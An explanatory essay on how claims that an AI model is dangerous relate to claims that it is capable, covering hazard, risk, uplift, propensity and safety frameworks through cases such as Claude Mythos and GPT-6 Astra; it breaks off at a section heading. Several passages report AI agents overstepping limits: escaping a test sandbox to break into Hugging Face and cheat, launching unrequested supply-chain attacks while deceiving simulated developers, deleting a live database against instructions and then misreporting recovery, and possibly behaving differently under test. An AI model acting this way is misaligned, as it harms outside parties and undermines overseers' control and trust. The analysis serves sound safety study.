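# Capability claims and danger claims: must a warning about an AI model show that the model is powerful?

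## What capability, hazard, risk and uplift mean

AI companies sometimes withhold a finished model, or give it only to selected users, because they judge it too dangerous for general release. OpenAI did this temporarily with the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic did it with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Critics often answer that the company has not shown the model to be powerful. They assume that a warning about danger is really a claim about ability, so a company that cannot prove the ability should not give the warning.

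The two ideas are easy to confuse. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports, from more than two dozen unnamed sources, that many staff at the two companies no longer believe the newest internal models can be safely released. Axios, the news site that published the article, also ran it under a second headline that described the models as "too powerful to ever release". Too unsafe and too powerful are different complaints. Some of what Mills reports supports the claim that the models are too powerful, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem more than 150 years old, that an Anthropic mathematician presented with the help of an unreleased Claude model. Some of it bears on whether they are too unsafe, such as her sources' statement that the models are hard to contain in internal tests.

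A *capability claim* is a statement that a model can do certain tasks at a certain level. A *danger claim* is a statement that a model, made available in a certain way, could cause or enable serious harm. Whether a danger claim requires a capability claim depends on how a handful of terms are defined. Engineers used several of these terms long before anyone applied them to AI.

### What a model can do, and what it tends to do

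A shop that sells cleaning supplies might keep a drum of concentrated hydrogen peroxide, a bleach, in a locked storeroom. The pharmacy across the road might sell the same substance in small bottles, diluted to about 3 per cent.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, defines capabilities as the tasks that a person or system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The conditions matter because a model does better with good instructions, more computing time or the right software around it. Researchers call the effort to bring out a model's best performance *elicitation*. Nobody can be sure that elicitation has found that best performance, so OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats the result of any single round as a lower bound on what users may later get out of a model.

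*General capability* is how well a model does across many kinds of task, and people often summarize it in one index. The peroxide would score well on such an index for cleaning products, since it whitens, disinfects and lifts stains. But an index doesn't show how performance varies between tasks. Bengio and colleagues describe AI performance as "jagged" because leading systems answer expert-level questions in mathematics but still struggle to count the objects in a picture.

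A *dangerous capability* is one entry in that profile, the ability to do a specific task that leads to severe harm. The peroxide can burn skin and eyes, for example, and a model might be able to write working exploits, which are programs that use a security flaw to break into a computer.

Some writers define "dangerous capability" more narrowly. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno's guide for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reserves the term for a skill that "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Musheno pictures a gate, the point at which some harmful outcome becomes feasible for a given actor, and a ladder made of the expertise, money, materials and access that the actor already has, to which AI can add rungs. A model that explains uranium enrichment adds one, but an ordinary person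 still lacks centrifuges and fissile material, while a state with a civilian nuclear industry already had most of the rungs. On this usage, whether a skill is dangerous depends on who has access to it. That is a sensible thing to care about, but the plainer usage has an advantage for the present question because it applies "dangerous capability" to the ability alone and counts the actor's situation in the estimate of risk, so either can change without the other.

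*Propensity* is what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. Peroxide has something like a propensity, because it breaks down by itself into water and oxygen, and in a sealed drum the gas builds up pressure even if nobody misuses it. Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. CSIS points out that a model can have dangerous capabilities without a tendency to disobey, or the reverse. A perfectly obedient model may help a criminal, and a disobedient one may be too weak to do much damage.

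Capability and propensity can also combine. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. This took both the capability to break in and the propensity to try, when the test was supposed to stay inside the isolated environment.

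### Hazard and risk

Safety engineers keep hazard and risk apart. People who write about AI often do not, as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes, and even the careful definitions of hazard disagree:

| Source | What a hazard is | In the shop | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to argue that an AI system is safe | a potential source of harm | the drum | the trained model on the company's servers |
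| *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* | a condition that can result in a system producing harm | the drum standing next to a heater | the model with an open connection to the internet |
| Bengio and colleagues | an event or activity with the potential to cause harm | the spill | the release or theft of the model |

People who use different senses of "hazard" can argue even when they don't disagree. In the first sense, which is the most useful for discussing warnings, a hazard is something that could cause harm, however unlikely. A developer who calls an unreleased model a hazard is right in this sense even if no outsider ever uses it. A critic who has the third sense in mind takes the claim as a forecast and reasonably asks where the predicted event is.

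*Risk* is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Bengio and colleagues use this definition, as does Guide 51, an international standard for writing safety rules into product standards. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) contrast it with the definition in ISO 31000, a general management standard, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. That definition covers opportunities as well as losses, and the objectives can be commercial, so a delayed product launch could be listed in the same risk register as a cyberattack. Ziosi and colleagues prefer Guide 51 for AI because it focuses on harm to people.

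The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them and add up over the ways things could go wrong:

expected harm = (probability of harm 1 × severity of harm 1) + (probability of harm 2 × severity of harm 2) + …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that somebody steals the drum and injures 20 people. The expected harm is 0.02 injuries a year. If a better lock cuts the chance to 1 in 10,000, the expected harm falls to 0.002 injuries a year. The risk is now a tenth of what it was, but the hazard is the same because the peroxide is just as caustic.

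*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues for basing limits on the misuse of AI on expected harm, which depends on both the model's capability and the conditions of its release. Expected harm multiplies probability by severity, so it treats a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths the same as one certain death, and a person who gives extra weight to catastrophes will want a different rule. Because release conditions affect the estimate, a danger claim is incomplete until the speaker has said who gets the model and on what terms. Calling a model "too dangerous to release" under one set of terms doesn't imply that it is safe under others. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

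### What the model adds

A real hazard may make little difference if people could already cause the same harm by other means. *Uplift* is how much better people do a task with the model than with the tools they already have. *Marginal risk* is the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools and models pose.

Uplift and marginal risk both depend on what the comparison is with. The drum in the store adds little to the pharmacy's small bottle if someone wants to disinfect a bathroom sink, but a great deal if they want to burn somebody, because the weak solution will barely do that. If the hardware shop next door sold identical drums to anyone, the locked one would add almost no risk to the town, however caustic its contents. Uplift also does not necessarily add marginal risk, because somebody may get much better at one step of a plan and remain stuck at the next, which is Musheno's point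 about the missing rungs.

How much uplift a model provides depends on the baseline, and sources use different baselines in ways that affect real disputes. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help relative to the tools available in 2021, before the current generation of chatbots. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk relative to the models and other technologies that exist at the time. A new model that only matches one already free to download could therefore provide large uplift over the 2021 baseline but none over existing models. A developer who announces that the model has crossed a threshold and a critic who replies that other models can do the same may both be correct.

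OpenAI partly accepts the critic's baseline. If it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably hazardous system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements. It may do so only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI acknowledges the change publicly, and its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's.

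### Safeguards, thresholds and safety frameworks

*Safeguards* are measures that limit misuse or misbehaviour. The shop has a lock and a sales ledger to guard against thieves and ill-meaning customers, and a vented cap on the drum because of the peroxide itself. OpenAI similarly separates safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against misaligned models. For malicious users, it lists refusals that hold up under attack, monitoring of use, and restricting access to people it has reason to trust. For misaligned models, it lists, among others, oversight of the model's actions and limits on its permissions. Most of these safeguards lower the risk without changing the model's underlying ability.

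A *threshold* is a level of dangerous capability, set in advance, at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. The shop might lock up any bleach stronger than 12 per cent. The manager can measure a bleach's strength in a minute, but she can only guess at the yearly chance of a theft that ends in injury. AI developers use capability as a stand-in for risk for a similar reason. Bengio and colleagues define a *risk threshold* differently, as a limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable risk, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* would move developers closer to that kind of limit. The drawback of the shop's limit on strength is that it ignores the quality of the lock and the drums next door.

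A developer's safety framework turns these concepts into a procedure. OpenAI's April 2025 framework starts from ways a model could contribute to severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI, and sets two levels in each area. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High level if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses, first with automated tests and then, where necessary, with closer study by experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership,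 which decides. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025. These are typically built from commitments of the form "if a model can do this, we will do that", and most such arrangements are voluntary.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, designates Astra as the company's first model to meet the procedure's upper threshold, Critical, in cybersecurity. In August, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising its rules. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI describes a safety review before a model may move from research to use by employees, and from there to outside customers. The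 company says it has held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Being right and having grounds

Evidence about a model's danger comes in three main kinds. Capability tests give the model tasks and score the results. Uplift studies compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Behavioural tests put the model in situations where it could deceive, cheat or exceed its instructions, and record what it does.

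Suppose the label has fallen off the drum. Whether the contents could injure someone depends on what they are and who can get at them, and a laboratory report would not change that. The manager may or may not have good reason to tell her staff that the drum is dangerous, depending on what she knows. She might have a delivery note, or know only that the previous owner kept the drum locked up. Even excellent evidence would not guarantee that she was right, and she could also be right by luck.

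OpenAI first said that Astra might reach the Critical level and later that it did, citing further evidence and additional evaluations. Critics who reply that a developer has not shown its model to be powerful are also talking about evidence. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the fears a distraction and also said that "we have to shut the labs down" if their models prove unsafe. That condition also concerns evidence, but "prove" doesn't specify how much proof is needed or who must supply it. What evidence a speaker needs before making a danger claim is a separate question from what must be true of the model, and of how people can access it, for the claim to be true.

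## Whether calling a model dangerous implies that it is powerful

Critics who want proof that a model is powerful before they will listen to a warning about it usually assume that the warning itself claims the model is powerful. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, responded this way to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld because of its skill at breaking into software. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport wrote that some early tests by security researchers suggested Mythos was a version of Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, "tuned to perform better on a handful of benchmarks". He complained that many people had taken the company at its word and covered the release as a catastrophe.

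The argument behind such a demand has five steps:

1. A model can contribute to a harm only if it can do something that produces the harm.
2. Being able to do that thing is a capability.
3. So a claim that a model is dangerous implies a claim that it is capable.
4. Whoever asserts something must be able to show what it implies.
5. So anyone who calls a model dangerous must prove that it is powerful.

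The first three steps are nearly right, but the fourth is false as stated. The fifth would not follow even if the first four were true, because it introduces the term "powerful", which can mean several things that "able to do this harm" does not.

### What a model "can" do

People use "can" to describe almost anything, including things that aren't agents. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, repeat a colleague's example: "that asteroid can cause a mass extinction event on the earth". An asteroid needs no skill to do this. If a model "can do" harm only in this sense, the first step of the argument is true but trivial, because it means only that harmful things can cause harm.

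Harding and Sharadin's own definition for AI is stricter. A model is capable of something exactly when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they do not assume models have intentions.

On the strict definition, some harms involve no harmful capability. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the right dose of a medicine. The danger arises because it can't answer the question correctly, and it might also fail if somebody asked it to plan a poisoning. Spam does require a real capability, writing a passable message, but weak models have it, and the harm comes from sending ten million copies. Proving either danger would not require proving that the model has an impressive capability, and real systems can be dangerous in both ways.

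Harding and Sharadin also separate what a model can do from what people can do by using it. A model that could not create malware itself might still enable inexperienced programmers to create it. Someone who has written most of a malicious program may only need the model to explain an error message. In such cases, calling the model dangerous implies that the programmer and the model can create malware together, which a test of the model alone could miss.

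Harm does not always require reliable success, either. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between capabilities that are completely absent, partially present and robustly present in a model. A model that writes a working exploit once in 100 attempts is far from robust, but an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of at least one success. Repetition only helps when attempts take little time and money and the attacker can tell which one worked, as with software running on the attacker's own computer. Somebody trying to grow a pathogen can make far fewer attempts.

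A danger claim implies a capability claim if "capability" covers anything the model does, or helps people do, that leads to the harm. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), which is about structured arguments that a system is safe, notes that developers have so far relied mainly on "inability arguments", in which a model is safe because it is not capable of causing a catastrophe. These arguments assume that a model must be able to cause a harm to be dangerous, so a developer who used one to justify releasing a model can't consistently deny that its warning about a later model implies a capability. But the capability in both cases is the ability to bring about a particular harm, which doesn't depend on how well the model does at anything else.

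### Four meanings of "powerful"

People who ask whether a model is really powerful may have any of four things in mind:

| "Powerful" in the sense of | What the speaker claims | Does a danger claim imply it? |
|---|---|---|
| high general capability | The model does well across many kinds of task | No |
| a specific dangerous capability | The model can do, or help with, a task that leads to severe harm | Yes, if the harm depends on a skilled task |
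| a lead over models already available | People can do something with the model that they could not do as easily before | Only if the claim is that the model adds danger |
| a jump above the trend | The model is better than past progress would have led people to expect | No |

In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, published in April 2026, Gary Marcus argued that a system need not be artificial general intelligence (AGI) to cause harm. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a longtime critic of the AI industry's claims. He called it a red herring whether Mythos was AGI, which is roughly a system that matches people across the whole range of mental work. His example was ChatGPT, which he says can't reliably run a timer, although people have linked it to delusions and suicides. He also doubted Anthropic's account of Mythos, guessing that the model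 was "probably not as bad as they say", and he found it telling that the company's report had very little on overall capabilities.

Those harms take no rare skill, so the example doesn't cover harms that do, such as breaking into a well-secured computer system. Marcus allowed for this when he added that Mythos might wreak havoc even if it was unreliable "outside of domains like coding and math". His warning still required the model to be capable in specific domains, but not in general.

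Marcus also wrote that Mythos was tuned to particular things and was no giant advance towards general intelligence. The blogger thezvi, who quotes the remark in *Claude Mythos #3*, replied that Anthropic had never claimed Mythos was AGI. Newport's description of a model tuned to a handful of benchmarks likewise doesn't contradict Anthropic's warning. If those benchmarks measure skill at breaking into software, a model tuned to do better on them could be exactly what Anthropic was warning about.

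### One missing step

Suppose a criminal group wants to lock a hospital's files and demand a ransom. The attack has four steps and fails if any one of them fails. Model A is better than Model B at almost everything, but Model B can write exploits.

| | Group alone | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's average score on general tests | – | 85 | 70 |
| Chance of finding out what software the hospital runs | 90% | 99% | 90% |
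| Chance of writing a working exploit for it | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| Chance of moving through the network unnoticed | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Chance of locking the files | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| **Chance that the whole attack succeeds** | **0.6%** | **0.9%** | **32%** |

The bottom row is the product of the four chances above it, which assumes that the steps are independent and that the group gets one attempt at each. Model A helps with three steps but hardly changes the result. Even a model that made those three steps certain could not raise the group's chance of success above 1 per cent, because the attack as a whole is never more likely to succeed than its least likely step. Model B helps with only one step but makes the attack about 50 times more likely to succeed.

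A critic could correctly point out that B scores 15 points below A, but B's developer would still be right to call B dangerous. A's developer could fully prove A's general capability and still have little to warn about, at least for this group. A second group might already have a 60 per cent chance of writing a good exploit, but only a 5 per cent chance of moving through the network unnoticed. With the other figures unchanged, its attack would have a 2 per cent chance of success alone or with model B, and a 56 per cent chance with model A.

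Overall scores hide such differences in practice too. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023), which estimates several abilities at once from a system's pattern of successes and failures, reports that systems with similar overall performance can have very different levels of capability. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, adds that a score is not very informative unless we know how hard the test was. Two systems that both score 99 per cent may differ a great deal if the test was too easy to tell them apart.

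In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) examined more than 12,000 cases in which people tried to use AI in cyberattacks, and picked out seven typical kinds of attack. They then used records of past break-ins and experts' estimates of cost to identify the stages that give attackers the most trouble. They argue that defenders can't decide what to do from a high score on a hacking exercise alone, because the score doesn't measure how far the model lowers the cost of carrying out an attack.

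The setting matters as well as the attacker. In an example from *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), a system's ability to classify things has a different significance in health care or criminal justice than in recommending entertainment.

### When a warning implies a lead

A model can be dangerous even if it is no more powerful than existing models. But a developer who withholds a model usually means that releasing it would make people less safe than they are now. That can only be true if the model lets somebody do something they could not do before, or could not do as easily. A claim of added danger therefore implies that the model has some advantage over the tools people already have.

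A model no more skilled than its rivals would still add danger if it were much cheaper or answered requests that they refuse. When Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, it solved only 11 of 50 hacking challenges, including one of the 12 rated hard. They concluded that the AI of the time mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities. A critic who compares only the models' best scores could miss that one is much cheaper to use.

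A developer may also have a reason to withhold a model that adds no danger beyond what available models already pose. A pharmacist may decline to sell a poison that the shop next door sells freely, because she doesn't want a part in what the customer does with it. A developer that reasons this way isn't claiming that its model adds danger, so it would be a mistake to ask for evidence that the model is ahead of others. It would also be misleading for the developer to say that withholding the model had protected the public.

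Two of the three objections in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, by Marcus, were that freely downloadable models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than recent models. The first, if correct, weakens a claim that Mythos added danger. The second weakens it only if the improvement was too small to matter to anyone, and showing that Mythos was on trend would not prove that.

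### Gates on a trend

How fast models improve is a separate question from what attackers need. In November 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that AI's abilities in cyberattacks were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Abilities would grow about 2.8-fold in a year on the first estimate and 5.9-fold on the second. A model five times as capable as its predecessor of a year before would therefore be well above the first trend and slightly below the second, even though the revision did not change how hard any computer was to break into.

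A model exactly on trend can still be the one to worry about, as an image from CSIS shows. CSIS pictures skills and resources as a ladder leading up to a gate, where a harm becomes feasible. It specifies that the gate's height represents only how hard the harm is to reach, not how bad it would be. Suppose an attack takes ten rungs and a criminal group has six. The first year's best model adds one rung, and each year's best model after that adds one more than the last, so the group has seven rungs with the first model and ten with the fourth. A line through the first two models would have predicted the fourth perfectly, yet no earlier model would have let the group carry out the attack.

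The blogger Scott Alexander has a similar illustration, which thezvi quotes. In it, an AI starts with an IQ of 100 and gains one point a year. On a benchmark where every task requires an IQ of 120, it scores nothing for almost 20 years and then jumps to 100 per cent. Alexander used the example to show that a badly chosen benchmark can make steady progress look sudden, and to argue that the progress behind Mythos had been mostly continuous. thezvi answered that sometimes the tasks above a fixed level of difficulty are the ones that matter, and then the effect on the world really is sudden. The two views are compatible, because Alexander was describing the model's ability and thezvi was describing what people could do with it.

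Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, describes a "threshold effect" in which people could dismiss each earlier increase in risk by saying that nothing had happened yet, until that argument no longer sounded defensible.

However, thousands of groups might want to carry out the attack, and they start with different abilities. If their starting points are spread evenly, each new model enables a few more of them to carry it out, and the danger rises as smoothly as the model's ability. The developer could then have given much the same warning about the previous model and will have reason to give it again about the next. The warning can single out one release only if many groups lack the same ability. Exploit writing is a plausible candidate, since Rodriguez and colleagues list it among the stages that have confined complex attacks to well-resourced groups.

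Mythos Preview does not clearly fit the trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, and puts the model about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. thezvi sees no break in the trend in the model's overall progress after accounting for its greater size, but adds that being able to train models of that size again was effectively a break too.

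In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the later model's tests and risks, Anthropic describes the model's ability to do AI research as "on the expected trendline of improvement". In the same passage, it warns that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic evidently did not think that a warning about weapons required a leap in the model's other abilities. The example is only partial, because AI research and weapons work are different skills, so it does not show a single skill reaching a dangerous level at the expected pace.

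### What an assertion commits the speaker to

The fourth step of the argument is that anyone who makes a claim must be able to show what it implies. Hardly any warning would meet this standard. The shop manager with the unlabelled drum tells her staff that it is dangerous because the previous owner kept it locked up. Her claim implies that the contents are corrosive, poisonous, flammable, or harmful in some other way. She can't show any of these things, but the previous owner's precaution still gives her a reason to believe the drum is dangerous.

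If people had to prove everything their claims about danger imply, critics couldn't say that a model is not dangerous either. That claim implies that no user, with any tools and any amount of patience, will cause serious harm with it. Nobody can show this, because any one round of tests gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

There is something right in the fourth step, and probability theory helps to say what it is. If one claim implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first:

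P(someone can do the harmful thing with the model) ≥ P(the model is dangerous because of it)

A developer who sees a 30 per cent chance that its model could enable a serious attack must also see at least a 30 per cent chance that the model can supply what the attacker lacks. The developer can't coherently say that the model is probably dangerous in this way and that it has no idea whether the model has that ability. But a reason to think something 30 per cent likely is much weaker than proof. How strong the reason must be before the developer gives a warning depends on how much harm false alarms and silence would do.

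The fourth step holds only in a weaker form, that anyone who asserts something should have some reason to believe what it implies. With this weaker step, the argument's conclusion is that anyone who calls a model dangerous should have some reason to think it can do the harmful thing or help someone do it.

### The best case for the demand

A critic can accept all of this and still insist that the developer show evidence of a specific capability when the warning is about catastrophic misuse, because such a warning is almost entirely a claim about that capability. For example, "This model could let an ordinary criminal break into a hospital" means that the model can do the part of the job that ordinary criminals can't. Without support for that claim, the developer's warning is unfounded.

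If people have come to harm after using a chatbot, investigators can study those cases without testing what the chatbot can do. An unreleased model has no such history. Its developer may have indirect evidence, such as an earlier model that could almost do a dangerous task, and this could justify a guarded warning. A confident warning seems to require evidence that the new model can do the task.

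The security blog flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* demands evidence of the specific ability that Anthropic said was dangerous. Anthropic had announced that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. According to flyingpenguin, the word "thousands" appears only once in the model's 244-page system card, where it refers to transcripts staff had reviewed. The blog also objects that the card has no count of the flaws, no breakdown by severity and no rate of false positives. These complaints are about the ability to find flaws, not general intelligence or the trend, and answering them would have directly strengthened or weakened Anthropic's warning.

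Small details of a test can change what such a warning means. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines the widely repeated claim that Mythos could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 72 per cent of the time. The test used an imitation of Firefox without some of its critical defences, and nearly all the successes relied on two bugs that developers have since fixed. Without them, Mythos fully succeeded 4.4 per cent of the time. The post concludes that readers should treat the documents released with a model as advertising. One commenter replied that telling customers your product may be extremely dangerous is not a common way to sell it. That is a fair point about Anthropic's motives, but it doesn't show whether 72 or 4.4 per cent better indicates what an attacker could do.

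In this form the demand is reasonable, and much narrower than a demand for proof of power. A critic can fairly ask how well the model writes exploits and, if the developer claims to be preventing added danger, how much better it writes them than the tools attackers already have. A low score in law or biology would not count against the warning. A lack of published evidence also does not mean that the developer has none. The most convincing proof that a model can write exploits is a working exploit for a flaw that nobody has fixed, and publishing it would give attackers what the developer is trying to keep from them.

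## Danger without high capability, and capability without danger

If danger and general capability are separate, some real systems should have plenty of one and little of the other, and several do. In each case, how dangerous the system was depended on something that an overall capability score leaves out, such as a single narrow skill, the number of people relying on the system, what they gave it access to, or what it tended to do without being asked.

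### A molecule generator, a flattering chatbot and a deleted database

The American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals uses machine learning to look for new medicines. According to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022), the company was preparing a conference presentation on how somebody might misuse such tools. Staff made small changes so that its software favoured toxic compounds, and in under six hours it was proposing deadly ones. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) published the result in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* as a warning to their own field.

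The software could not have written an email, so it would come near the bottom of any index of general capability. Its danger came from one narrow skill, and how great that danger was is open to argument. von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the idea of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" because the world already has enough of them. A group that wanted to poison people could choose a known poison, and it would still have to obtain the ingredients and make the poison. This is a good objection about marginal risk, but its strength does not depend on how capable the software was at other tasks, such as law or mathematics.

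A ChatGPT update in April 2025 created a danger that involved no rare skill. OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then the chatbot's default model, and the new version flattered people. OpenAI said it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. One user posted a reply that praised them for stopping their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The routine test results had looked good, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release. Some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

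The update comes close to a controlled comparison because the versions before and after it could do roughly the same things, so a change in ability can't explain the change in danger. Flattery became dangerous because about 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, by OpenAI's count at the time, and some of them trusted its advice on serious matters. Nobody knows how many users acted on what they read in those few days, so the episode is better evidence that the update was hazardous than of how much harm it did.

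Coding agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer, can do damage because they are unreliable. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Deleting a database takes little skill. The agent was dangerous because it had permission to delete the database and did not reliably follow instructions.

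A better agent should make fewer mistakes of this kind, so evidence that the agent was weak would have strengthened a warning about it. But capable agents can still make them. Anthropic describes how a researcher asked an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to end one evaluation running on a server. The model shut down all the similar evaluations, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful.

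### Models that go beyond their instructions

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorization. Jain had the same complaint about how it reported its work to users. Both complaints concern how the model behaved, not how much it could do. The Turkish state news channel TRT Haber reported in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. British government testers had found that model faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra at breaking into a simulated network, so OpenAI was evidently willing to release a very capable model.

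Jain also described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness". An agent that gives up at the first obstacle is not much use, but one that never gives up may bypass obstacles put there on purpose. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Customers would normally consider that an improvement, but it may partly explain why the model was hard to keep within bounds.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a similar tendency in GPT-6 Astra before its release. It gave the model a security test inside a simulation and switched off the classifiers that normally block help with cyberattacks. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the simulation had no internet access and the model received a summary of earlier failed attempts. AISI was looking for attacks on software outside the test, particularly supply-chain attacks,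 in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people install. In some runs the model used invented identities to deceive the simulated developers who had to approve its code.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5 never did.

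It is tempting to read these figures as marks for hacking. But nobody had asked for these attacks, as an examiner would in a capability test, so a model that could carry one out every time but never tried would score zero. A model that always tried and always failed would score zero as well. The figure is a product:

share of runs with a completed attack = share of runs with an attempt × share of those attempts that succeed

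GPT-6 Astra might have tried in 29.2 per cent of runs and always succeeded, or tried in 58.4 per cent and succeeded half the time. GPT-5.5 might have refrained from trying, or tried and failed. Researchers would have to count failed attempts as well as successes to find out.

AISI's Zero Energy test, by contrast, does measure capability. AISI told the models to take control of part of a simulated company network that had strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Greater skill must account for some of the 29.2 per cent, and a critic could suspect that it accounts for most, because GPT-6 Astra beats Sol on both tests. But GPT-6 Astra completed no supply-chain attack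 in about 70 per cent of the runs where nobody had asked for one, even though it broke into the hardened network in every completed run of the Zero Energy test.

GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, the model still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target, so unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation. AISI's main reservation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. A model might attack more freely if it believes nobody can get hurt, or behave better than usual if it suspects a test.

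OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* ranks the two models the other way round, with Astra better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, OpenAI recorded 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket. Both results could be right, because Astra may behave better than Sol in ordinary work but worse in one unusual situation, where earlier attempts have failed and an attack on an outsider might help. Even in OpenAI's simulation, Astra set off more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. A propensity depends on conditions, as a capability does, so the 29.2 per cent figure is not a general estimate of the chance that Astra will attack someone.

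Sometimes an event reveals a hazard before any test does. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents had attacked it, and only later did OpenAI confirm that the agents came from one of its own tests. Hugging Face did not need the models' scores to know that they were hazardous. Such an event proves that a harm is possible, but it doesn't show how often to expect it, because nobody has counted how many times agents could have done the same and did not.

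AISI's own testing comes closer to giving a rate. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs (about 8 per cent) an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. OpenAI says that the instructions had identified the networks in scope. Because the rate is pooled across several models, it is a poor guide to any one of them. Of the 19 actions that AISI catalogued, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had rated Mythos 5 as better aligned than other developers' models, while warning that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. The incident is compatible with that rating, since a model can behave well on average and still behave badly in an unusual setting.

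### Strong models behind barriers

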